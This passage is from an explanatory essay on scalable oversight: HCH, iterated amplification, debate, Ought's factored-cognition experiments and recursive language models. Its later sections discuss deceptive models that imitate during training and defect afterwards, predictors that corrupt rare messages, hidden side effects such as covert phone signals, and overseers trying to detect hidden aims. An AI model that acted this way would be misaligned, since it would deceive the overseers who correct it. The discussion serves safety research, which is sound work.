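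Hubinger also showed that approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling can solve at least the problems that weak HCH can. But his proof covers only the versions that score the model by how close its answer is to the person's own, and these versions behave like imitation.

### How debate compares

Debate needs only a fraction of the tree. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to some large number. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 169, with 95 below 500 and 74 above. The first figure is right and the second is one too high, so her opponent, Bob, challenges the upper half. Alice has to split that half in two and give a count for each part, Bob picks the false one, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge checks. For a range of $10^{100}$ numbers,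 the debate would take only about 330 rounds. HCH could halve the range in the same way, but its copies would have to count both halves each time.

Debate can solve only problems in PSPACE because Irving and colleagues allow the number of rounds to grow only polynomially. The same limit applies to a tree of consultations with polynomial depth. In Hubinger's second proof, weak HCH can solve problems beyond PSPACE because one question can lead to another for exponentially many levels. Debate requires less work from the judge, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of queries the judge makes needs to grow only logarithmically with the question's length.

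### What the theorems leave out

All the proofs for HCH assume that Hugh already knows a correct algorithm, in the form of rules for a Turing machine that solves the problem. His copies only run it. That is enough for counting primes but not for approving the payroll program, because nobody has rules for deciding whether a program is safe to use. One commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that a problem's complexity class doesn't show how to find a method for solving it. In the commenter's example, someone asks a general AI for the aerodynamic efficiency of a wind turbine, and the AI contributes something complexity classes don't measure, the idea for a fast new algorithm that people could have used all along if anyone had thought of it.

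Complexity classes also describe people poorly, because they describe how work grows with the size of a problem, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and patience. Another commenter could solve any logic puzzle of a notoriously hard kind if it had fewer than ten conditions, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P.

In the longest exchange under the post, a commenter argued that no real model can reach the optimum that the theorems describe, because nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. If so, existing safety arguments for these schemes would not establish that any trainable model is safe, because they also describe models at their optimum. Others objected that an ordinary computer can solve small cases of problems outside P, though not large ones.

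Hubinger accepted that arguments about the optimum may not carry over to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the schemes, but he concluded that they need guarantees that hold away from the optimum. Another commenter compared the theorems to proofs that a learning algorithm would succeed given unlimited data and computing power. No real system has either, but the commenter still trusts an algorithm more if it has such a proof. The commenter found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the one for debate, because nobody expects HCH to work by simulating a Turing machine, whereas debate is supposed to work in practice by narrowing down a disagreement.

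The theorems are useful for rejecting schemes, since a scheme that reached only P even at its optimum would give a person little that they couldn't have worked out alone. But the theorems are not evidence that a particular trained model is safe. Irving and colleagues had already called their own complexity arguments "analogies only", and wrote that what matters in practice is how debaters behave when they play nearly optimally.

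One unrealistic assumption in the original theory of debate is that the honest debater can simulate exponentially many steps if necessary. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this assumption with protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could judge with enough careful analysis. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also warn that some classic theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail when the procedure includes human judgements that nobody has written down as an algorithm. Hubinger's first proof avoids this problem because a copy of Hugh can make any judgement that a step requires.

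### Whether training would find the optimum

In November 2026, the learning theorists Lechner, Pathak and colleagues raised a more basic problem. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, they argue that the complexity results show only that a winning strategy exists, and that training may not find it. They also doubt that computing power will set AI systems apart from people. It is widely held that a standard model of computation, allowing for quantum computers, can efficiently simulate any physical computer. If so, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, appears to solve a very hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. They conclude that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

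In this model, debate is a series of rounds. In each round, one debater proposes an answer to a new question, the two debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides, and they never see the true answer.

Their simplest example has one yes-or-no question, repeated every round, and two possible arguments. The judge always gives the true answer after one argument, and adopts the opponent's answer after the other, uninformative one. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and keeps them for as long as it wins. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the uninformative argument. If the opponent then agrees with it, the judge does too, and the proposer keeps winning with the wrong answer forever.

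An opponent trained to win a debate should never agree with the proposer, but the usual mathematical objective allows it to. Under that objective, the opponent minimises its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer's argument is unanswerable in every round, so all replies score equally badly. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided. An opponent that minimises those always disagrees, and the proposer finds the right combination after 1.5 losses on average.

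This correction isn't always enough. In another of their examples, debaters who oppose each other can be wrong in half of all rounds even with the better objective, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth are wrong at most once. The judge's errors also do disproportionate harm. In some problems where the debaters would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, $k$ wrong verdicts cause mistakes in proportion to $k \times d$.

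Lechner and colleagues built these examples to make learning fail, so they don't indicate how often it would fail in practice. They do show that a theorem about the best possible strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The same applies to HCH, because Hubinger's results describe the model with the lowest possible loss but don't show that training would reach it. Training may be easier with iterated amplification than with debate, because the model gets a full answer to imitate instead of only a verdict. In the 2018 experiments, that was enough for small puzzles.

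### The price of a literal tree

A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked Christiano how hard a problem HCH could solve with limited resources: ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to send to the level below. The top level has one person, the next has ten, and the bottom has a billion. The total is

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^9 = 1{,}111{,}111{,}111$$

people working for a day each, or about three million person-years for one answer. Nine-tenths of that work is on the bottom level, and each further level would multiply the total by ten.

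If everyone could send all ten questions at once, the whole tree would take about ten days to finish. If every question depended on the answer to the previous one, only one person could work at a time, and finishing would take three million years. HCH itself has no such delay, because its machine answers immediately.

Christiano guessed that this tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the people could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader doubted it because a day isn't even long enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical person in the tree would do all day. The thread contains no reply. Nobody has run an experiment near this scale, so the guess shows how high Christiano's hopes for HCH were but isn't evidence of what it can do.

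If each of the 1.11 billion people in the tree carried out one step of a Turing machine, together they would do about as much computation as a laptop does in a second. Hiring people makes sense only if they contribute reasoning that nobody knows how to write as a program, and Hubinger's theorems do not cover that kind of reasoning.

### What distillation saves

Iterated amplification replaces most of this tree with a model. To produce one training example, a person spends a day on a question and makes ten calls to the current model. Each call replaces a subtree of 111,111,111 people. After training, answering a new question takes one call.

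Training requires many such examples, but far fewer than the number of people in the tree. The most demanding puzzle in the 2018 experiments took 24,000 calls to the program that played the person. If each call were a day of someone's work, that would be about 66 years. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* warns that realistic tasks will need many more examples, but even a million days would be less than a thousandth of the work in one literal tree. The extra computing was also modest, because each training answer took only three to ten calls to each of two models, and the researchers used each answer about ten times.

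One call to a distilled model uses a limited amount of computation, so it can replace the work of 111 million people only if that work contains patterns the model can learn or repetition it can skip. Some problems in EXP offer no such shortcut, because every correct method takes exponentially many steps on the hardest cases. A model that is practical to run will get some of those cases wrong. Distillation therefore can't correctly replace the full computation for some of the problems that make the theorems impressive. It looks more promising for problems like protein folding, where the cases that come up in practice have a structure a model can learn.

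The model also has to be very accurate at each level before it can help with the next. Errors build up faster in a wide tree than in the parcel puzzle, where each answer relied on only two others from the model. Suppose a person needs ten correct answers, and the model is right 99% of the time, with independent errors. The person then gets all ten only about 90% of the time. If the next model is no more accurate than that, a person one level higher gets ten correct answers about 37% of the time. A ten-level tree can work only if people notice most of the errors in the answers they receive, or ask questions so that a few wrong answers don't matter.

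The researchers dealt with this in the puzzles by starting with small ones and moving to larger ones whenever the model matched at least 85% of the amplified system's answers. In real tasks, gaps in the training questions would add to the errors, because later models would learn from any bad answer to an unfamiliar question.

Distillation makes answers much cheaper to produce, but it does not resolve the doubt about calculus. If one day is too short for a person to understand the ten answers they get back, the amplified system will give poor answers, and the model will learn to give the same ones.

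## Would a tree of human consultations reach good answers?

A tree of people who each have one day could still reach good answers if they can divide the thinking so that nobody needs more than a day's understanding. Two open questions about ideal HCH are whether people can divide the thinking this way and whether they would mislead one another. Even if the ideal tree would succeed, a trained model might copy it imperfectly and lose the qualities that made the tree attractive.

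### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question from a field of physics you have never heard of. You can consult up to 100 fast copies of yourself, and each copy has 15 minutes and can consult up to 100 more, forming a tree. Three full levels of copies would add more than 250,000 hours of thought, although nobody would have time to learn the field. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can answer hard questions this way, by splitting them into small questions that each need little context.

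Working with little context is the hard part. A team designing an electric car also divides up the work, but the person designing the battery knows that it is for a car. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans count a smaller task as self-contained only if someone could solve it without knowing about the larger one. Someone working on part of a physics problem need not know that it concerns physics. The requirement is this strict because a model has to learn from examples, and researchers can collect thousands of examples of what people do in ten minutes, but not of what they do in ten years.

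In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a critique of iterated amplification, which was published with Christiano's point-by-point replies as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). Yudkowsky asked how the hypothesis could hold for a tree of people who know only arithmetic but are bright enough to learn algebra in a day. They would have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. He could not see how they would do it, except by blindly carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program.

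In the discussion below the exchange, Christiano argued that people can divide knowledge among many people once they can write it down formally. One copy can handle condition A and another condition B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both" without reading either. A commenter doubted that this would work if each person had ten minutes, but thought it might if each had a week, because they could spend a day or two absorbing what others had found and the rest of the week adding to it. On this view, the hypothesis could be true for week-long tasks even if it is false for ten-minute ones, though longer tasks would make training examples more expensive.

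Skills that people cannot write down are harder to divide. For example, someone who has learned through long practice to judge a scientific theory at a glance may be able to do so only with the whole theory in mind. Christiano accepted that the tree could not copy such a skill piece by piece and would have to learn it again from the evidence. Hubinger raises a similar doubt about flashes of insight. If hard problems need them and trees of people cannot reproduce them, amplification will be too weak to be useful. The tree could instead generate a huge number of candidate ideas and check each one. But a search that large may also turn up ideas that fool the people checking them, so the checking would have to be very reliable.

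### What organisations suggest

Companies and governments already divide hard thinking among many people, and critics of factored cognition think their record is discouraging. Ten engineers designing a device that contains a laser, for example, would spend much of their time explaining their parts to one another, because the best fix for a fault in the laser may be to change the software, or to find out that the customer never needed such precision. If 100 people replaced them, each with a tenth of the time, nobody would know enough to spot such a fix.

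Critics see the same problem when a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law would. A person overseeing a more knowledgeable model is in much the same position as the owner.

Some work clearly divides well, as assembly lines and competitive markets show. But iterated amplification has to handle whatever questions people need answered, and a single part that nobody can split may block an answer. It is also not enough for a team to match its best member, because it can do that by letting that member solve the problem alone, which nobody in HCH has time to do.

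Defenders reply that the copies of Hugh all want the same thing, so they do not compete for promotion or credit. Economists' explanations of why organisations waste effort mostly depend on people having different interests. Labour is also not scarce in the ideal tree, so 99% of it could go into checking and coordination. Hugh could work out an elaborate procedure once, and every copy would know it.

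Critics answer that start-ups of about 20 people with a common goal still have trouble coordinating, often because sharing a goal does not give people all the information they need. Hugh may not know how much work a request will cause someone else, and that person may not know how much the request matters to Hugh.

With free labour, the copies below Hugh can do any amount of checking, but Hugh has no more hours to read what they send back. The engineers struggled because one person needed to keep several facts in mind at once, and adding people doesn't solve that. The evidence from organisations is therefore strong evidence against trees in which everyone has a few minutes, and weaker evidence against trees in which everyone has weeks. We can infer little from it about a billion identical people, because no such organisation has existed, though real organisations tend to coordinate worse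 as they grow.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tried to test the hypothesis directly. From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber, with help from Ought's team, led a relay experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before a new player took over. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players solved four of the 40 puzzles they started.

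Some players opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and one participant recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read them. In the longest relay, with 41 players, one wrong line of code was still there at the end. Players made more progress when someone had left a task they could understand without the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

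The low success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The players worked for 48 hours, or only 72 minutes per puzzle, and a single programmer might have needed as long. The players had little practice, and they worked in a line instead of a tree. They also had the whole puzzle in front of them, so their tasks were often not self-contained. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and Goldhaber concluded that the experiment provided little evidence about factored cognition in general.

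Ought next had people answer questions through trees, but found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. In March 2019 it switched from producing answers to evaluating them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game about reviews of music albums, in which a judge had to work out what the reviewer thought but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honest and the other meant to deceive. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions. Each question started a new game, in which another judge had to decide which expert's reply to believe. The experts could say anything, but any quotation had to be real.

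After several months, Ought had not shown that the judges could reliably find the honest answer. It had hoped players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies worked only for this game. Simple mistakes could also let the deceptive expert win, so Ought began to consider having several people do the same task and vote. The trees were still too large. One ran for more than two months without reaching a verdict, even though 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 questions. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which made the game much more like debate.

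A simpler experiment produced numbers. Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The experts supported each claim with quotations, or with smaller claims that had their own quotations, while another expert added quotations against it. Judges then saw one step of the argument each and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed. The experiment collected 2,722 judgements, and these were the results when Ought chose the cut-offs that worked best:

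| What the judges saw | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The arguments helped, but the second level added almost nothing to the first. Judges disagreed so much that accuracy depended on how Ought combined their estimates. For the two-level arguments, three other ways of combining them gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, so even 69% is probably too high. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and some judges of two-level arguments could read more text than the others.

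The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The review seemed to support this by calling the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Details scattered through the review, such as one character being a college graduate, made clear that they were older, but nobody could fit these details into a short quotation, so a judge could evaluate the step sensibly and still get it wrong. In another case, the smaller claims showed that a reviewer was glad a film banned in China was reaching audiences, but they didn't show that the reviewer was glad about its political message reaching them. Judges missed the difference, and the opposing expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations.

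Ought proposed larger trees and objections in the expert's own words, but it had not tested either. It later built Elicit, an AI research assistant. In a public question session, the *AMA*, its staff described Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition because people supervise its reasoning steps and not only its results. But a useful product does not show that people can divide most hard questions. The human experiments do not settle this either, and the largest was many orders of magnitude smaller than the trees Christiano had in mind.

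### Answers that spread through the tree

Even a capable tree might give answers that Hugh would not endorse. A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* imagined a "universal answer", a text so persuasive that anyone who reads it gives it as their own answer, whatever the question was. Let $u$ be this text and $M_u$ a machine that always returns it. If Hugh consults the machine on every question, then for every $Q$

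$$H(Q, M_u) = u = M_u(Q)$$

so $M_u$ satisfies the equation that defines HCH. The reader also gave a milder example, in which the machine is irrationally convinced that God exists and says that nobody can communicate the proof.

Hugh can rule out $M_u$ by answering small questions without the machine, because his answers to those will not be $u$. But this only prevents the universal answer from arising solely because the machine already gives it. Someone in the tree could still write a harmful text, and others could pass it on.

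Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores the question about Fridays and instead reports, with a gripping argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Copies higher up have to choose which messages to pass on, and they may choose the most gripping ones, true or not. Critics call this memetic selection, by analogy with the natural selection of genes. It can happen even if everyone is honest. In Christiano's tree of 1.11 billion people, if one in a million wrote such a message, about 1,100 people would do so, and the most persuasive message would have the best chance of reaching the top.

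Hubinger thinks people can prevent this because the ideal tree consists entirely of people whose actions its designers control. The designers should therefore be able to ensure that all the optimisation, meaning the search for effective plans and arguments, comes from the people and not from memetic selection. For instance, they could instruct every copy to answer only the question it received and to report any message that changes the subject. Hubinger accepts that people in the tree might still carry out a harmful strategy, by accident or on purpose.

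This control is a real advantage over systems whose behaviour nobody chose. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, similarly suggests that iterated amplification might, in the best case, let developers steer the search away from inputs that could trick a model. But instructions determine what people try to do, and memetic selection can still spread ideas that they fail to catch. For example, a rule against changing the subject does not stop a persuasive but false answer to the question Hugh asked.

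Shorter messages would leave less room for harmful text, but would also leave out more of what people need. Wei Dai describes this dilemma in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, for systems that learn from people how to be corrigible, which means accepting correction and helping people stay in control. A system that shows people large pieces of information may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted judgement, but one that shows them small pieces misses information it needs. Ought's judges saw pieces near the small end of this range, and the activists' ages were lost as a result.

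### When nobody sees the whole

Yudkowsky's main objection to ideal HCH is that good people can form a system that is not good. He compares HCH to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules to reply to messages in Chinese. The replies make sense, but the person doesn't understand them. If the messages were restaurant orders, Yudkowsky points out, the person could not use them to order a favourite dish. In the same way, people who pass notes around a tree for a day cannot apply their values to a plan that none of them understands.

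Hubinger's complexity proofs strengthen this objection, because a copy who carries out one step of a computation can do so without knowing what the computation is for. A copy told to change a 0 to a 1 can't tell whether this helps someone design a medicine or a weapon. Hugh's good intentions therefore matter least in the strategy that gives HCH its greatest theoretical power.

Christiano agreed that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole, but he argued that systems turn harmful because something in them is searching for harmful results. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful search, and repeat. A commenter objected that pressure toward harmful results is always present, even among ordinary people who work for one another. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove this pressure but did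 not claim to have done so. He said it could come from work that people do deliberately to stay competitive, from memetic selection, and from harmful planning by the people themselves.

The disagreement is then about how people divide up the work. The copies can object when they see something wrong if Hugh can split the payroll question into parts whose purpose each copy understands, but not if the only way to reach an answer involves steps that make no sense to anyone. Christiano also saw it as a dispute about whether people can decompose cognitive work, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Splitting the work into parts that people understand also makes faults easier to find, but does not guarantee that people will find them, since debate has produced arguments in which experts know there is an error but cannot locate it.

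### Does the imitation have to be exact?

Yudkowsky saw one great attraction in the method, which was that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would have exactly that person's qualities, with no hidden additions. By contrast, suppose developers reward a model for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else. It might also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals.

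But imitating a person perfectly is harder than outperforming them. For example, building a program that beats Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, is easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. A model that could imitate a person perfectly would probably have to be more capable than any human, so developers would need a way to trust a very powerful system before they could use it for amplification.

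How much an imperfect imitation matters depends on the kind of imperfection. A model that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less clever would be unlikely to hide a phone transmitter in a program, but one that people merely could not tell apart from him might hide anything they were unable to notice. Developers could not tell from the average error on a test which model they had.

Christiano had earlier suggested training a large number of predictors, comparing their predictions of what a person would say, and asking the real person when they disagreed. Yudkowsky calculated what this might cost. Suppose the tree sends a quadrillion messages and a bad predictor needs to corrupt only a billion of them, or one in a million. It can then give honest predictions nearly all the time. After $n$ tests in which the real person gives the honest answer, its odds against an honest predictor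 are

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

After a million tests the odds are still about 0.37 to 1, and they fall to about one in 1,000 only after seven million. At one day per test, seven million tests would take a person more than 19,000 years. Christiano thought that better mathematics could probably reduce this to a small, fixed number of tests per bad predictor. By then he had become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would rule it out, and even a tenfold slowdown seemed almost hopeless to him.

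So Christiano gave up exact imitation and relied on two other methods. In informed oversight, a more capable overseer examines a weaker model's actions with some access to its internal workings, so that the overseer can recognise harmful side effects. The second is a group of methods for finding situations in which the model would behave very badly, or for proving that there are none. Christiano said both were hard problems, and wrote that if either turned out to be impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". The change gives up much of what Yudkowsky liked about the proposal, because its safety now depends on being able to inspect a model rather than on copying a good person.

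### Do small errors grow?

Errors in one round of iterated amplification carry over into the next, but they do not have to grow. A simple model shows when they do. Let $e_n$ be the error after round $n$, $d$ the new error that each round of training adds, and $a$ the share of the old error that survives amplification:

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + d$$

Suppose $d$ is 1%. If people notice half of the mistakes in the answers they receive ($a = 0.5$), the error never rises above 2%. If each mistake affects one and a half later answers on average ($a = 1.5$), the error reaches 13% after five rounds. When the research group EleutherAI tested the language model GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, accuracy dropped from 66% with one level of nesting to 17% with three, even when the model worked in steps.

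Christiano's reply distinguished mistakes from bad aims. He expected imperfect imitations to "mess up all over the place", so amplification would have to correct their mistakes, but he hoped that less capable models would not be more hostile. He also argued that a corrigible model would want its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even if it understood those preferences only roughly. Small errors in the model's aims would then shrink from round to round, which means that $a$ in the equation would be below 1.

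*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that the basin is an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, understand what is wrong and design a fix. Corrigibility stops the system from interfering with this work, but the engineers still have to do it. The objection seems right for errors that nobody has noticed, because a model that is trying to pass on Hugh's preferences can still pass on its own misunderstanding of them.

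### A model that only appears to imitate

The trained model might also have learned an aim of its own. Hubinger uses the term "inner alignment" for the question of whether a model is really trying to do what its training rewarded. A model with a different aim might imitate Hugh throughout training because doing so serves that aim, then stop when circumstances change. Measuring how well it imitates Hugh would not expose this deception.

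A commenter on Yudkowsky's critique quoted his usual comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people came to care about many things that used to go along with having descendants, not about the number of descendants as such. Christiano answered that nobody was trying to prevent this during human evolution, whereas developers can train a model on cases where the intended aim and its likely substitutes lead to different actions, and can test it when it appears to be unobserved. He added that they can also supervise each model with an overseer that is at least nearly as capable, while Yudkowsky tends to assume a huge gap in capability between the two.

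Hubinger describes how amplification could supply that overseer. Whenever developers update the system that the model imitates, a person inspects the new model with help from the previous one, looking at its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. In a stricter version, the developers also train the model to lower this overseer's estimate of the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. The overseer is always at least as strong as the systems the model has learned to imitate.

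However, the model may be stronger than they are if it finds a more efficient way to do what they do. Hubinger thinks it has to find one, or the method will be too inefficient to compete. Even a weaker model may be able to hide its aims from a stronger overseer if hiding them is easier than detecting them. He suggests that checking for a property that rules out deception could be easier than searching for deception itself. One such property is myopia, which here means choosing an answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the answer's consequences. To check for myopia, the overseer would still need tools that reveal how a model chooses its answers.

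### Which of these disputes could evidence settle?

Experiments can test how well people or models divide up hard questions. The most useful ones would use questions with known answers, limit how much any one participant can do, and measure whether accuracy keeps rising as the tree gets deeper. Christiano expected good demonstrations within one or two years of the 2018 exchange. When a reader asked about them two years later, he said he did not think they had appeared and that progress was much slower than he had hoped. His team was then working on physics problems that he considered easier than inventing Hessian-free optimization. The missed forecast is only mild evidence against the hypothesis, because recruiting and training people made large trees impractical before language models made them inexpensive.

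Researchers can also measure whether errors grow by planting a false answer low in a tree, counting how often it reaches the top, and repeating this with more persuasive falsehoods and different instructions. That would test Hubinger's confidence in choosing what the people in the tree do. It would not reveal a text that appears once in a billion messages, so a good result in a small tree would not guarantee safety in a very large one. A rule that makes every chain of questions end would settle the dispute over fixed points without an experiment.

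Inner alignment is the hardest to settle, because a deceptive model and an honest one can give the same answers in every test. Researchers could make progress by training models with hidden aims and testing whether overseers who have not been told the aims can find them. A high success rate would support Christiano's hopes for informed oversight, at least for models no better at hiding their aims than the ones tested.

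## What do language models gain from consulting copies of themselves?

Ought's trees of people took months because each question had to wait for a person to work on it. A language model can replace the person at every position in the tree. One call to the model receives the question and writes smaller questions, fresh calls answer those or split them further, and the first call combines the answers. Each call receives only the text passed to it, so it has as little information about the rest of the tree as one of Hugh's copies would.

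Trees made only of models are much cheaper to test, but researchers can use them to study only a narrower question. In HCH, Hugh decides at every level which questions matter and how to weigh the answers, so the verdict is meant to be his. If a model makes all those choices, the verdict on the payroll program is the model's, and so is the judgement of how much risk the company should accept. Researchers score these trees against known answers, so a good score is evidence that splitting questions helps a model get them right, but not that the result matches any person's judgement.

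### Two early systems

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged more than 100,000 words, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one was left. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries for individual steps, judging each summary only against the passage or summaries it was made from. Because nobody had to read a whole book to give this feedback, each training example was over 50 times cheaper.

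On 40 new books, the best model's summaries were much worse than human ones on average, though people who had read the books scored about one in twenty of the model's summaries 6 out of 7. Some errors came from splitting the books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model had only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance.

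In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought had a developer design the tree and repair it. The developer ran a simple version on questions with known answers, read the record of every call to find the step that failed, and split or rewrote that step. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65% on 20 test cases. Accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%. Most of the improvement came from helping the model find the right passages in a long paper.

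### How a Recursive Language Model works

In both systems, people decided how to split the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, left that decision to the model. Their system, released in December 2025, works as follows:

1. The system stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session, which runs code a few lines at a time. The main model, or root, sees only a short description of the input, such as its length and opening words.
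2. The root writes code to inspect parts of the input, for example by printing the first ten lines. The system runs the code and shows the root a shortened version of the output.
3. When a piece of text needs careful reading, the root's code sends it to another model call along with a question. A loop of two or three lines can send every piece of the input to a separate call.
4. The answers come back as variables in the session, not as text that the root has to read. The root's code can count them, combine them or send them to further calls.
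5. The root repeats these steps until its code stores a final answer, which the system returns.

Suppose the task is to count how many of 5,000 customer questions are about a place. The root can send the questions out in batches of 50, have each call label its batch, and add up the labels in code. The variables serve the same purpose as the pointers in strong HCH, because they let the root handle a text it never reads in full.

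With one level of recursion, the calls in step 3 are ordinary model calls. With more levels, each call can open its own session and make further calls. The researchers also tested a version without these calls, in which the root could use code but had to do all the reading itself. Comparing results with this version separates the benefit of recursion from the benefit of keeping a long input outside the model. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, with the average cost per question in brackets.

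| Benchmark and input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Code, no sub-calls | One level | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA: questions about a body of code (23,000 to 4.2 million) | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| BrowseComp-Plus: research questions over 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | 0.0 (input too long) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG: labelling and counting entries (131,000) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
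| OOLONG-Pairs: listing pairs of entries that meet a condition (32,000) | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two benchmarks, most of the gain came from keeping the input outside the model. GPT-5 in OpenCode, a standard coding tool, scored about as well (64.0 and 94.0) once the researchers put the input in a file. Recursion made more difference on the last two, where nearly every line of the input matters and a model has to interpret it. Without sub-calls, the root model had to guess an entry's meaning from keywords. OpenCode scored only 4.8 on the pairs. These two tests have only 50 and 20 questions, so the difference between 56 and 58 on OOLONG is too small to be meaningful, but the gap on the pairs is too large to dismiss.

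The GPT-5 root sent its sub-questions to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, so it was not strictly consulting copies of itself. This kept costs down. The median run cost less than a direct call to GPT-5, but a few runs where an answer was hard to find raised the average.

More levels of sub-calls did not help every model. With Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the score on the code questions fell from 66.0 without sub-calls to 44.0 with three levels, and the cost rose from $0.18 to $1.65. The model often made coding mistakes, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them. It also tended to make thousands of calls for simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

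### What depth adds in theory

In March 2026 Yang and colleagues published a theorem about a simpler design, in which a model pauses, sends a subtask to a fresh context and gets back only the answer. They define local space, $S(n)$, as the length of the longest text that any one call has open when the problem has length $n$. If $S(n)$ is at least $n$, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}\big(2^{O(S(n))}\big) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}\big(O(S(n)), \infty, \infty\big)$$

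The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in $S(n)$. The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with local space proportional to $S(n)$, with no limit on the depth of its calls or the total text they produce. A model that writes all its reasoning in one continuous text would need exponentially more space.

The saving does not reduce the total work. It is possible because each call needs only the input and the number of the step it computes, as in Hubinger's second proof for weak HCH.

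This result depends on the depth of the recursion. If the number of levels has a fixed limit, recursion can solve only problems that a single model could solve by periodically summarising its notes and deleting the originals. Adding tools or a more elaborate controller doesn't extend what recursion can solve, provided the tools obey similar bounds on time and memory.

Zhang and his co-authors used at most three levels, so the exponential advantage does not apply to their system. The theorem also assumes that every call can hold the whole input, but their longest inputs were about 40 times what GPT-5 can read at once. Splitting a very long text into pieces the models could read therefore explains their gains.

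### What a model learns when it sees less

Isolated contexts may also change what a model learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. Both networks in a pair learned from the same worked solutions, but at each step one saw the whole solution so far and the other saw only the current subtask.

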